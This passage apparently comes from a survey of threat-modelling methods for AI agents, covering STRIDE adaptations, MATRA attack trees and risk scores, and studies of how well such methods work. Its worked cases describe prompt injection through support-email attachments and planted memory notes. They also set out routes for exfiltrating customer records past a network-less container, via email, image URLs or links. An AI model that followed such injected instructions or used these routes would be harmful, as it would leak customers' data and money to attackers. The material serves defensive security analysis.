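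In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid prefer to start from the assets an attacker wants to affect. These include the model, its training data, the inputs and outputs, and any documents the system retrieves to add to a prompt. For each vulnerability already in the threat model, whether ordinary or specific to AI, the analyst records how it could affect these assets. When researchers publish a new attack, the analyst compares what the attack requires with what the recorded vulnerabilities would give an attacker.

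Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that this scales better than working through each new attack from scratch, because the team analyses the product once and reuses the result. They also have teams write down and justify their assumptions about parts they can't inspect. The shop would have to do this for its rented model, and might write that it "may follow instructions in any text it reads". That assumption would justify most of the redrawn diagram. But a list of assets covers only objects, so the shop would still need to add who may cause a refund and for whom.

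Microsoft's 2026 guidance also starts with assets, including less tangible ones such as users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. It recommends deciding early what the system must never do. For the shop, that might be refunding more than the purchase price or paying into an account that didn't make the purchase. The refund service is a good place to enforce these limits, because they apply regardless of what led the model to make the call.

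Its advice on priorities breaks more sharply with common practice. Many teams multiply likelihood by impact, but Microsoft considers this misleading at large scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends setting the priority by impact and using likelihood to choose the type of response. The 2026 STRIDE-AI multiplies the two, so the chatbot's score fell from 4 × 5 = 20 (critical) to 2 × 5 = 10 (medium) after the defences went in, although a successful attack would have been just as harmful as before. Microsoft's argument is convincing for an agent with millions of users, but multiplication is probably fine for a small shop that handles a few dozen complaints a day.

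### Dropping fixed roles, or following the path

Bishop Fox thinks STRIDE still works for agents and that only the assumption of fixed roles needs to be dropped. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor, and it may be a trusted insider for one part of the system and a hostile outsider for another. Bishop Fox finds that the threats would hardly change if an ordinary program replaced a simple agent that only fetches travel profiles from an internal database.

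Treating an agent as a store or a flow as well as a process adds no new category to the table, because a process already receives all six threats. The gain comes from treating the agent as an actor whom the shop doesn't fully trust. According to Bishop Fox, some organisations begin by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. If the shop does this, the call to the refund service crosses a trust boundary, so a conventional analyst will ask what the service checks before it pays and will find the fraud using the existing categories.

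Schneider objects that a review of one component after another can pass every component and still miss the attack. An office assistant might have authenticated mailbox access, a filter on retrieved documents, a model with no direct privileges and a list of approved tools, so that each part looks fine on its own. Yet EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, led from an incoming message through retrieval and planning to a leak, and the system was designed to perform each of those steps. Schneider recommends applying STRIDE to the path as well as to its parts.

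Schneider divides an agent into five zones to find paths: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. The Hill Street fraud enters through an input surface as a friendly email and moves into memory. Six weeks later it affects the assistant's planning, and then a tool makes the payment. An analyst who follows the text from zone to zone will see how the email and the payment are connected, whereas the standard table lists them in separate rows.

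The criticism is fair to STRIDE per element, though Microsoft's engineers knew of the weakness. Hernan and colleagues had warned in 2006 that secure components don't guarantee a secure system. Leaving out later steps was partly deliberate. *Threat Trees* (2014), an appendix to Shostack's handbook, covers only "first-order threats" and omits what an attacker might do next, because including it would produce a maze of nearly identical trees. This is sensible for ordinary software, where an attack usually begins by breaking some rule, and preventing that also prevents the later steps. In the Hill Street case no access rule is ever broken, so a method that looks only for the initial violation finds nothing.

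Paths can also lead to harm without an attacker. Agentic Threat Modeling rates one such path as the most dangerous in its expense example. The model invents a rule, a search of the policy documents returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim. The scenario is plausible but not a recorded incident, and the ranking is a judgement. This path would be hard to find by examining the policy store, because every document there is genuine.

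Schneider adds a quick check that Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. A session is dangerous if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The refund assistant has all three because it can read order records, receives email from a mailbox and sends replies. The check is for data leaks. Theft requires less, since the fraudulent refund needs only an untrusted email and a tool that pays.

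A team can use both approaches. Treating the agent as an untrusted actor takes little effort and leads directly to the checks on its tool calls. Following paths is slower, but it is a better way to discover that a note, a delivery instruction or a tool description can influence those calls. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of elements, so Schneider draws attack trees only for the paths that look most dangerous.

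## Attack trees for an agent: a case study with risk scores

An attack tree can show the whole path from an incoming email to an outgoing payment in one drawing. In *MATRA* (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment), Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) drew such trees for a personal AI agent and gave them risk scores. The method adapts NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, so the case is a good test of how well older methods work on an agent. However, nobody attacked the agent, and the scores are the analysts' own ratings.

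### The developer's assistant

In the case study, a solo developer runs an online booking platform for businesses and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on their workstation. The developer messages the agent on Telegram with tasks such as checking the latest sign-ups or deploying a fix. The agent can run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, send messages and search its long-term memory. A plugin lets it read and answer customers' support email.

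One production database holds the platform's customer records, bookings and invoices. The public website, the payment software and a reporting dashboard depend on it. The agent queries this database from the shell, and the password is in a file in its workspace. It makes tool calls without asking anyone to confirm them. In an access matrix, the agent's row would be nearly as full as the developer's.

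Van hamme and colleagues begin with what the developer could lose. For each asset they ask how badly the business would suffer if its confidentiality, integrity or availability failed. A Low impact means a quick recovery, and a High one means a long recovery or none. Seven assets produce nine impact scenarios:

| Asset | Impact scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| API credentials | Keys leak | High |
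| Messaging accounts | Customers or contacts receive unauthorised messages | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Conversation history and memory | Long-term memory contains planted text | Moderate |
| The agent application | A configuration change weakens its security controls | High |
| Production database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| Production database | Customers' personal data and bookings leak | High |
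| Production database | Bookings or invoices become corrupt | High |
| End users | Customers receive phishing messages from the agent | High |

The agent application is on this list as an object, although the agent may also be the subject that changes the configuration. The end users are on the list because they trust messages from the developer's accounts. The Moderate rating for memory seems right for damage to the memory itself, but a planted note like the one about 12 Hill Street matters more as a route to one of the other harms.

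The analysis has four threat sources:

- A malicious customer has little technical capability but can write to the support address.
- A competitor has moderate capability and wants the customer database or the source code.
- An opportunistic outsider, with low to moderate capability, plants instructions on web pages that the agent may visit.
- An accident has no capability or intent, and includes the model's own mistakes.

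Besides hostile attacks, NIST's guide already counted accidents as threat sources, including human error, equipment and software failures, and natural disasters. Van hamme and colleagues add that an analyst should always include accidents when a system can execute tool calls by itself.

### Four levels, from a harm to an email

Each tree has four levels. The root is the impact scenario, such as the leak of customer records. The second level contains the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve to cause the harm. Each objective branches into techniques, such as indirect prompt injection. Each technique branches into vectors, which are specific ways to use it on this system, such as a support email with a hidden instruction in its attachment.

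Every scenario in the case study has two objectives. When there is an attacker, the first is to manipulate the model's behaviour. The second depends on the type of harm: getting data out for a leak, executing an unauthorised action for corruption, or consuming excessive resources for disruption. The analyst takes techniques from published catalogues such as OWASP's, then uses the data flow diagram to find the vectors.

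These fixed levels avoid a common problem with attack trees. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) found that the nodes of published trees can be goals, events, situations or plain objects, sometimes all in one tree. One tree it examined has nodes labelled "Database" and "Workstation", so the reader has to guess what happens to the database. Attack tree notation also has no symbol for an asset, whereas the root in MATRA always names an asset and a harm to it.

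The levels also make the trees easier to maintain. When researchers publish a new injection technique, the analyst adds it under one objective and can see which scenarios it affects. Schneier recommended similar reuse in 1999, in which the finished tree for one program becomes a branch of a larger tree.

### The scoring rule

The score starts with the vectors and works upwards:

1. Compare the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires. The result is the capability fit. For a low-capability attacker it is High if the vector needs little skill, Moderate if it needs moderate skill and Low if it needs a lot.
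2. Estimate the residual success likelihood, which is how likely the vector is to work despite the existing controls. If no control applies, this is High.
3. Combine the two ratings into one likelihood for the vector, using the table below.
4. Within each objective, take the highest likelihood among its vectors.
5. Across the objectives, take the lowest of those results.
6. Multiply this by the impact, counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

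| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

If *ℓ*(*v*) is the likelihood of vector *v*, the whole rule is:

risk = impact × min over objectives (max over vectors *ℓ*(*v*))

A score of 9 is very high, 6 is high, 3 or 4 is moderate, 2 is low and 1 is very low. We take the maximum across the routes to each objective because an attacker can choose the easiest one. The attacker must achieve all the objectives, so the hardest one limits the attack, and we therefore take the minimum across them. The capability fit follows Schneier's advice to combine an attack tree with knowledge about the attackers, since their skill, money and willingness to take risks determine which branches matter.

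### Stealing the customer records

In the main worked example, a malicious customer wants other customers' data. They email support and hide instructions in an attachment, perhaps as invisible characters. The agent opens the attachment, queries the customer records from the shell and sends the results to the attacker within a single turn.

| Configuration | Manipulating the model | Getting data out | Overall likelihood | Risk |
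|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Container without network | High | High | High | 9 |
| The same container, a recipient allow-list and output sanitisation | High | Low | Low | 3 |

By default, the agent can send the records with curl, a command-line program for transferring data. The obvious remedy is to run its tools in a container, an isolated environment on the same computer. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* documentation page, the container is off by default. Once the developer turns it on, it has no network access unless they allow it.

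The container blocks curl, but the score remains 9 because the rule takes the highest likelihood in each objective and other good routes are still open. OpenClaw's gateway, the part of the harness that handles messages, stays outside the container, so the agent can still email the records to the attacker. It can also include an image in its Telegram reply with the records in the image's web address. The developer's Telegram client fetches the image automatically, which sends the records to the attacker's server. An ordinary link would also work if the developer clicked it.

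The third configuration adds a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites web addresses containing encoded data. Van hamme and colleagues then rate every way of getting data out as Low, and the risk falls to 3.

The injection objective stays High in every configuration because the agent, like the refund assistant, has to read customers' emails, and no defence can rule out a successful injection. Under the scoring rule, a filter that lowered this objective to Moderate would reduce the default risk to 6 but would not change the risk in the third configuration, where getting the data out is already the harder step. This supports Van hamme and colleagues' advice to spend effort on what the agent can do.

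The ratings for the second and third configurations are less convincing. The agent reaches the database from the shell, so a container with no network would normally cut off the database too, and the agent would have no records to send. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the case study that the tool needs access to the database. The developer would therefore have to make an opening in the container's isolation, and the risk depends on what else can get through it.

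A worse problem with the allow-list is that it has to include customers, because the agent answers support email, and the attacker is a customer. Tran-Truong and colleagues' proof covers this kind of destination, so the check must also consider what each message contains and let customers receive only their own bookings. This per-call authorisation is harder to build than a list of addresses. The browser also runs outside the container in this deployment, and neither of the added controls limits which pages it opens. The score of 3 therefore assumes that the controls close every route, which these two may not do.

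### The cancelled bookings

The next scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command that selects bookings by age but doesn't check whether they are unpaid. The database cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software attempts refunds for completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

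This tree also has two objectives, although "conditions" would be a better word, since nobody is trying to achieve them. The model must behave unexpectedly, and the resulting command must actually change data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first as Moderate and the second as High, because the agent can write anything to the database. Combining the lower rating, Moderate, with a High impact gives a risk of 6.

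The remedy they score is a read-only role, a database account that can read data but not change it. It lowers the second condition to Low and the risk to 3, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. Another of their suggestions still lets the agent request a change, but the database holds the change until a person confirms it. That should work well if the person sees how many paid bookings the change would remove. The developer could also give the agent a single operation that cancels only unpaid bookings, like the debit right in Sandhu and Samarati's bank example.

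Checking authority alone would not have caught the mistake. The developer is entitled to cancel any booking, the agent was acting for the developer, and no one else's text was involved, so this is not a confused deputy problem.

The score of 6 is open to question. The study rates the impact of accidental database corruption as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High, but it uses the High rating for this accidental scenario. With the Moderate rating, the risk would be 4, or 2 with the read-only role. The combination table would raise the score from 6 to 9, because it turns a Moderate chance with no controls into High. Van hamme and colleagues depart from the table and cap the chance at the model's inherent error rate, which makes sense because a lack of controls can't make the model err more often. The advice to use a read-only role is more reliable than the score, because the role lowers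 the risk under any of these readings.

### Why a conventional tree would omit it

An analyst who starts from an attacker's goal would probably miss this scenario. A tree for "corrupt the booking records" might include injected emails and stolen passwords, but each branch would start with something an attacker does, so the tree would omit an honest request from the developer. MATRA avoids this by working through each harm separately for each threat source, including accidents.

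Since the early 1960s, safety engineers have drawn fault trees, which break a system failure down into smaller failures. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, describe attack trees as their security counterpart. Engineers can also combine the two. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. The cause may be a damaged rotor or a loss of control. Control can fail because of a miscalculation or lost messages, and messages may be lost because an attacker floods the network. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds defences to these combined trees.

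It is less clear how to represent the effect of safety measures on security. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 ways to model the two together and found that none introduced a new construct for the interactions between them. Their standard example is a door that can trap people in a fire if it is locked and let burglars in if it is unlocked. The developer could face a similar choice over a tool for undoing database changes. It would help the agent repair a bad update, but it would also help an attacker who had taken control of the agent to hide one.

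Van hamme and colleagues write that accidents like the cancelled bookings are a "qualitatively new risk category", because in traditional systems harm on this scale typically requires an attacker. The claim is a little strong, since a tired administrator can leave out the same condition. The difference is that the agent writes new commands all day and nobody reads them before they run. Analysts can model this with existing tools, provided they include accidents.

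Automating the work won't necessarily prevent this oversight. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents read a program's source code, draw its attack trees and match each step to a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The system produced well-formed trees for seven cloud systems, and the matching was the main limit on its accuracy. A catalogue of attackers' techniques is unlikely to include a step as ordinary as a developer making a reasonable request.

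### Three small chances

MATRA's rule can also give the wrong answer when an objective has several moderately likely vectors. Suppose there are three, each with a 0.3 probability of success. The maximum is 0.3. If the vectors are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.66

which is more than twice as high.

The right figure depends on the threat source. An attacker who can make only one attempt will choose the best vector, so the maximum, 0.3, is correct. Oliveira and colleagues point out that attack trees usually rely on this assumption without stating it. Kolb and colleagues explain that fault trees use the total probability instead, because no one chooses which failure occurs. MATRA takes the maximum even for accidents, where the assumption doesn't apply. The assumption is also doubtful for prompt injection, since an attacker can easily send an email,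 plant a web page and hide text in an attachment.

Independence is also doubtful, because all three vectors rely on the same model. If the model follows hidden instructions in an email, it will probably also follow them on a web page. In the extreme case, all three succeed or fail together, and the probability is 0.3 again. For most agents, it is probably between 0.3 and 0.66.

A similar question applies to steps that must all succeed. The usual calculation, which *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) sets out, multiplies the probabilities of the steps within each attack and then takes the most likely attack. MATRA uses the minimum across the steps instead of their product.

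| | Three alternatives at 0.3 each | Two required steps at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| MATRA's rule | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| If they are independent | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| If they succeed or fail together | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The rule is therefore exact when events are perfectly correlated. When they are independent, it underestimates alternatives and overestimates required steps, so the overall score can be too high or too low. For the theft of customer records, the minimum seems a good approximation because the two steps are far from independent. Once the model has accepted the attacker's instructions, sending the data takes only one more permitted tool call.

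A coarse scale can hide the effect of many vectors. *strideSEA* (2025), another method that uses attack trees, assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to Low, Moderate and High. At these values, the probability that at least one of three independent Moderate vectors succeeds is 0.875, which is nearly High, but MATRA would still rate the objective as Moderate. In the third configuration for the customer records, the data can leave in four ways (curl, email, an image or a link). If each has a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one works is 0.34. Multiplying by 0.9 for the injection gives 0.31. strideSEA suggests that Low should mean less than about 0.3, so a scenario that MATRA rates as Low would be on the borderline.

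Van hamme and colleagues recognise that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend that analysts also look at the full attack surface, which is all the feasible vectors together. This would at least show the benefit of the container blocking curl, although the score doesn't change. They leave a formal way of combining uncertain vectors to future work.

### Where the ratings come from

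MATRA's inputs come from expert judgement, so its risk scores can be wrong even if the formula is right. In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) observe that it is very difficult to get reliable values for all the leaves of an attack tree. Data may exist only for some nodes, or only for nodes further up, or may be inconsistent. Their method therefore lets analysts enter values at any level. This would suit attack trees for agents, because an experiment can measure how often an injection leads to a harmful tool call without giving separate values for every cause.

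Van hamme and colleagues deliberately use coarse scales and publish the rating for each node so that others can check them. The score for the scenario where heavy queries disrupt the platform is hard to reproduce. In that scenario, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page, and the agent runs a query that combines every booking with every other booking. The default risk is 9, and time limits, cost checks and a cap on connections reduce it to 3. A risk of 3 requires a Low likelihood. Because the competitor has moderate capability, the published tables give that likelihood only if the query takes high skill to arrange, and a query that reads a whole table hardly takes high skill. With an easier vector, the likelihood would be Moderate and the risk 6.

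The ratings also lack a time frame. NIST's guide calls for one, such as the next year, and recommends using historical or empirical data to estimate the likelihood of accidents. Without a time frame, a "Moderate" chance of a faulty command could refer to one command or to a year of them. Suppose the agent makes four database updates a day and gets one in a thousand badly wrong. Over 250 working days, or 1,000 updates, the chance of at least one bad update is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

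An alternative is to estimate the components separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes models of AI-assisted cyberattacks with separate figures for the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the size of the harm. It also discusses Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. A network could include the model's tendency to follow injected instructions as a common cause of several branches, which would account for the correlation directly. Both approaches need more data than a solo developer is likely to have.

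That developer can reasonably use MATRA's scores to decide what to fix first. The scores don't measure how much safer a fix makes the system, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean the risk is a third of what it was.

### More than one agent

The case study covers a single agent, and Van hamme and colleagues expect that systems of several agents may need an extended method. For agents that run in parallel, *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) calculates a risk for each model in a set, then takes the average and the worst case. Neither the average nor the worst case by itself represents an attack that passes from one agent to another.

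Suppose only the shop's refund assistant reads email and only its payments agent can make payments. Each may look fairly safe when rated separately. The payments agent's tree needs a "message from the assistant" vector, with a likelihood taken from the assistant's injection branch. The notation allows this because one tree can become a branch of another. It works less well if the payments agent also replies to the assistant, because each agent's tree would then contain the other's, and an attack tree can't contain a loop. The analyst would have to decide how many rounds of messages to draw.

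## Studies of threat modelling methods in use

The threats found with an attack tree or any adaptation of STRIDE depend on the people using it. The inventors of these methods usually show that their method finds threats specific to AI, but this doesn't show whether a competent team using plain STRIDE would have missed them. Knowing how well people do with STRIDE on ordinary software helps to judge this.

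### What analysts miss

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes how 57 master's students analysed a system that newspapers use to publish online. The students worked in teams of about four, and security experts marked their reports. Ten teams analysed a version without security controls, and four teams later analysed one with login and permission checks.

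| | Ten teams, no controls | Four teams, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Correct threats per hour, not counting write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats overlooked | 64% | 69% |

The students found STRIDE fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Results also varied widely between teams. Among the first ten, the best team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while the worst found eight and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. Because teams varied so much, almost any method could look effective if it were judged by one strong team's results.

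The experts counted overlooked threats using STRIDE's own catalogue, which lists concrete ways each type of threat can occur. They decided which entries applied to the publishing system and counted an entry as overlooked if a team gave no example of it. A threat missing from the catalogue could not count as overlooked. This is a serious limitation for an agent, because a team could get a perfect score without noticing that a stored note can lead to a payment six weeks later.

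The correct threats were mostly tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. These categories have longer checklists and fill more cells in the STRIDE-per-element table than elevation of privilege, the category that includes the refund fraud, which therefore has fewer prompts.

Counting threats can also mislead. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared a technique that considers risk at the start with one that leaves it until the end. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats and described attacks in more detail. The other group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. Both groups found high-priority threats at about the same rate, presumably because the risk-first group worked for longer. A new method for agents could similarly produce a longer list of threats without finding more high-priority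 ones.

Small changes to STRIDE may make little difference. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction, in which analysts consider the exchanges between elements rather than each element. Mbaka's summary of this work in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2025) reports no significant difference in productivity or in the share of reported threats that were correct. An AI category could still help because it adds new information, but this needs to be tested.

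### Whether the diagram helps

Once a team has a list of threats, it has to decide which are real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with fabricated ones. Students given a data flow diagram and a sequence diagram, which shows messages between parts of a system in order, did no better than students given only the sequence diagram. Mbaka describes the two groups' performance as statistically equivalent, a stronger claim than failing to find a difference.

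*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes the plan for a follow-up that also tested advice from a language model. Its four groups received the diagram, the advice, both or neither. According to Mbaka, having both was no better than having one, which was no better than having neither.

The participants in these experiments were given threats that someone had already written down, whereas a team usually draws a diagram to find threats, so the results don't show that drawing one is a waste of time. But they are a reason not to assume that a more detailed diagram, such as one that separates the model from the harness, will help people judge a threat. For agents, a sequence diagram might be the better choice, since it would show the email, the stored note and the payment in order.

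### Three adapted methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most direct evidence on AI methods in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. In June 2025 they searched a research database for suitable methods and found 337 papers. They narrowed these to 137 by title and abstract, then to eight by full text. Four of the eight were for older machine-learning systems. The eight did not include MAESTRO or MATRA.

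Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues chose three methods published in 2024:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for data, models, environments and processes, and adds known attacks on machine learning.
- ADMIn organises threats by whether they affect datasets, models or inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. The user draws the system with special symbols for AI components, and the tool looks up threats to them in public catalogues.

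The researchers applied all three to a system at a small or medium-sized company that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, checks them, and writes market reports tailored to each customer. The diagram of the whole system had 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 flows and two external entities, but the analysis covered only the four processes that use language models and the flows into and out of them.

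Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues then compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for applications that use language models. One of the ten, weaknesses in how a system stores and searches text as numbers, did not apply to this system.

| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | | found | found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | found | found | found |
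| Supply chain vulnerabilities | | | |
| Data and model poisoning | found | found | found |
| Improper output handling | | | |
| Excessive agency | | | |
| System prompt leakage | | | |
| Misinformation | | | |
| Unbounded consumption | found | found | found |

The STRIDE-based framework missed prompt injection, a serious threat to a system that opens attachments from outside the company. This result depends partly on how the researchers matched threat labels. The framework includes "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour or get round the intended processing. Evasion is very close to prompt injection, but the researchers matched threats conservatively and did not count it as a match. They were more generous with data poisoning, which the framework doesn't list separately either, and accepted STRIDE's tampering category as equivalent.

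Still, the label probably matters to the people who use the output. One of the company's developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and the entry "evasion" might not have had the same effect. A team could get much of this benefit by adding prompt injection to its existing STRIDE checklist.

None of the three methods uncovered excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires. Of the ten risks, this one is most closely related to who acts with what authority. One of the flows into the process that generates reports carries authorisation data. With all three methods, the researchers noted that someone could plant false data in this flow, but they recorded no threat about the process's own authority. An access matrix would at least have required them to write down which customers' records the process can read, and on whose behalf.

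All the methods missed the same five of the nine applicable risks, and even this result may make them look better than they are. ThreatFinderAI draws on another OWASP catalogue, so it overlaps with the checklist used to score the methods. The checklist also can't show whether a method found the specific route by which one customer's attachment might affect another customer's report. The study had no group using plain STRIDE, so it can't show what the adaptations added.

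Seven members of the development team then rated the methods after reading a report on the results, without having used any of the methods themselves. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven questions, and every method scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. The report included the comparison with OWASP's list, so the ratings don't independently confirm that comparison. The developers also rated the STRIDE-based framework above ADMIn for finding important threats and ones they would otherwise have missed, even though only ADMIn found prompt injection. This is probably because one of ADMIn's three parts concerns attacks on models, and this company rents its models. Ratings like these are better evidence of what a team would be willing to use than of how well a method finds threats. The developers wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticketing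 system.

### ThreatFinderAI and the experts' list

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test of ThreatFinderAI by the tool's developers. Four experts first analysed a healthcare platform that trains models on clinical data and identified 44 threats. Seven people without security knowledge then analysed the same platform with ThreatFinderAI, and the experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. One of these four participants was a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI.

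This is encouraging, but the tool's catalogue contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so someone who accepted every suggestion would also have found all 44. The other 52 might be irrelevant, or they might be real threats that the experts missed. The evaluation doesn't report how many wrong threats each participant included, so readers can't distinguish skill from over-acceptance. It also has no comparison group that used plain STRIDE or only read the catalogue. The average usability score was about 62 out of 100.

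A second evaluation shows how a method that starts with assets can overlook a source of instructions. A law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from customer information and case files. It chose confidentiality as its main goal and customer data as its main asset. ThreatFinderAI found ten assets, and the confidentiality goal narrowed these to four. The analysis set aside the case files because they came from an outside service and weren't critical to the firm.

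But the model reads those files, so anyone who writes in one might influence the letter. An adviser was going to check every letter, which limited the danger, but relying on the same analysis would be much riskier for an agent that sent the letters itself.

The tool also ran 100,000 simulations, using ranges supplied by experts, to estimate the firm's losses. For lost customers, the experts expected between zero and five incidents in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges gives 750,000 francs, but the simulation's median was 1.8 million. Relying on the simulated figure without explaining this gap would be unwise.

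### When a test contradicts the analysis

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, collects 24 types of threat from 45 sources and links them to the assets they affect. Karagjaur applied the result to Mistral Small 3.1, an openly available language model, and gave it a completeness score of 0.93.

Karagjaur calculated that score by checking whether seven types of asset in the threat model, such as the input interface and the hardware, had counterparts in the real system. Six matched fully and one partly, which gives 6.5 / 7 ≈ 0.93. The score doesn't measure the share of threats the method found, and almost any language model in use would score well. The partial match was the training system, because Mistral has published little about it. Karagjaur therefore treated threats to training as inapplicable,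 but a lack of documentation is a reason for more caution.

Karagjaur also rated jailbreaks, prompts that try to get forbidden content out of a model, as less applicable because Mistral offers safeguards against them. Karagjaur then tested that rating with 73 text prompts from a public collection. Of these, 57 produced harmful output without Mistral's optional safety prompt, and 51 did with it. The safeguard made little difference, so the original rating was too low.

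In *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), Zambare, Thanikella and Liu built a prototype agent that monitors a computer network for suspicious traffic and adjusts its own settings. They used MAESTRO to identify ten threats, scored each from 1 to 27 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, and tested two of them.

In the first test, the researchers replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The time between updates to the agent's dashboard grew from the normal seven or eight seconds to more than 13. In the second, they added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that the network was in danger and recorded traffic for much longer, which produced a huge file and slowed detection.

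The researchers had given this type of poisoning a score of 9, the joint lowest of the ten, because they considered it hard to exploit. After the test, they described it as a low-effort, high-impact attack. In both studies, testing one threat revealed an error in the researchers' ratings.

Neither of Zambare and colleagues' tests supports their claim that STRIDE is inadequate for agents, because an analyst using the standard table would have considered both denial of service against the agent and tampering with its history file. The researchers edited that file by hand, so the tampering test assumes an attacker who can already write to the agent's memory. A more informative test would send network traffic that causes the agent to write the false records itself. An outsider could do that without access to the file, and an analyst using plain STRIDE would be more likely to miss it.

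### What practitioners use

Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* summarises a survey with contributions from more than 60 organisations, in which 88% of respondents said that STRIDE was part of their company's approach. IriusRisk's *State of Threat Modeling Report* found that most companies combine STRIDE with elements of at least three other methods. Few companies therefore seem to be choosing simply between STRIDE and a new method, so a fair test should also compare an adapted method with STRIDE plus a few additions.

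Some 37% of organisations named diagrams as a main source for identifying threats. In a survey by the software vendor Security Compass, *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), fewer than half of respondents did formal threat modelling for every release. Skipping it for some releases may be a problem for agents, since a new tool or source of text can change what an attacker can do.

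Knowledge of attacks on AI has also been limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 28 organisations, where most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Another study it cites interviewed 72 people and found that they had low awareness of security and privacy threats because their priority was making the system work. Researchers were trying to bring threat models closer to practice before the newest methods for agents appeared, for example in *Towards more practical threat models in artificial intelligence security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024).

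If many engineers know little about these attacks, an adapted method may help mainly by teaching them about the attacks. A short lesson on prompt injection might provide the same benefit with less effort.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies compares an adapted method with plain STRIDE on the same AI system under controlled conditions. Such an experiment could randomly assign teams to use plain STRIDE, STRIDE with a page explaining prompt injection, or the adapted method. If the teams given the page did as well as those using the adapted method, the method would have added little beyond the information on the page.

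To make the answer key, the researchers could build the agent in a safe test environment, attack it, and give it ordinary work to see what goes wrong by accident. They should not take the key from a checklist that one of the methods already contains. The tests would show some of the routes to harm, including any that use only permitted actions. The key would still be incomplete, so experts would have to judge any other threats the teams reported. Someone should first rewrite the reports in a common format, since the experts could tell from a phrase like "layer 3 threat" which method a team had used.

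A study that compares methods should report missed threats, wrongly identified threats and hours worked, with separate figures for the most harmful threats. If it counted only the threats found, a method that lists every possible threat could score best.

Scandariato and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many teams this would take. The share of threats that their first ten teams found averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.25. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

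*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / *d*²

teams. To detect an improvement from 0.36 to 0.56, *n* is 25, so three groups of four-person teams would need 300 people. If the adapted method doubled the share to 0.72, eight teams per group would be enough. That is 96 people, about as many as took part in Mbaka and colleagues' experiment on diagrams.

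## Tests of where deployed coding agents enforce access rules

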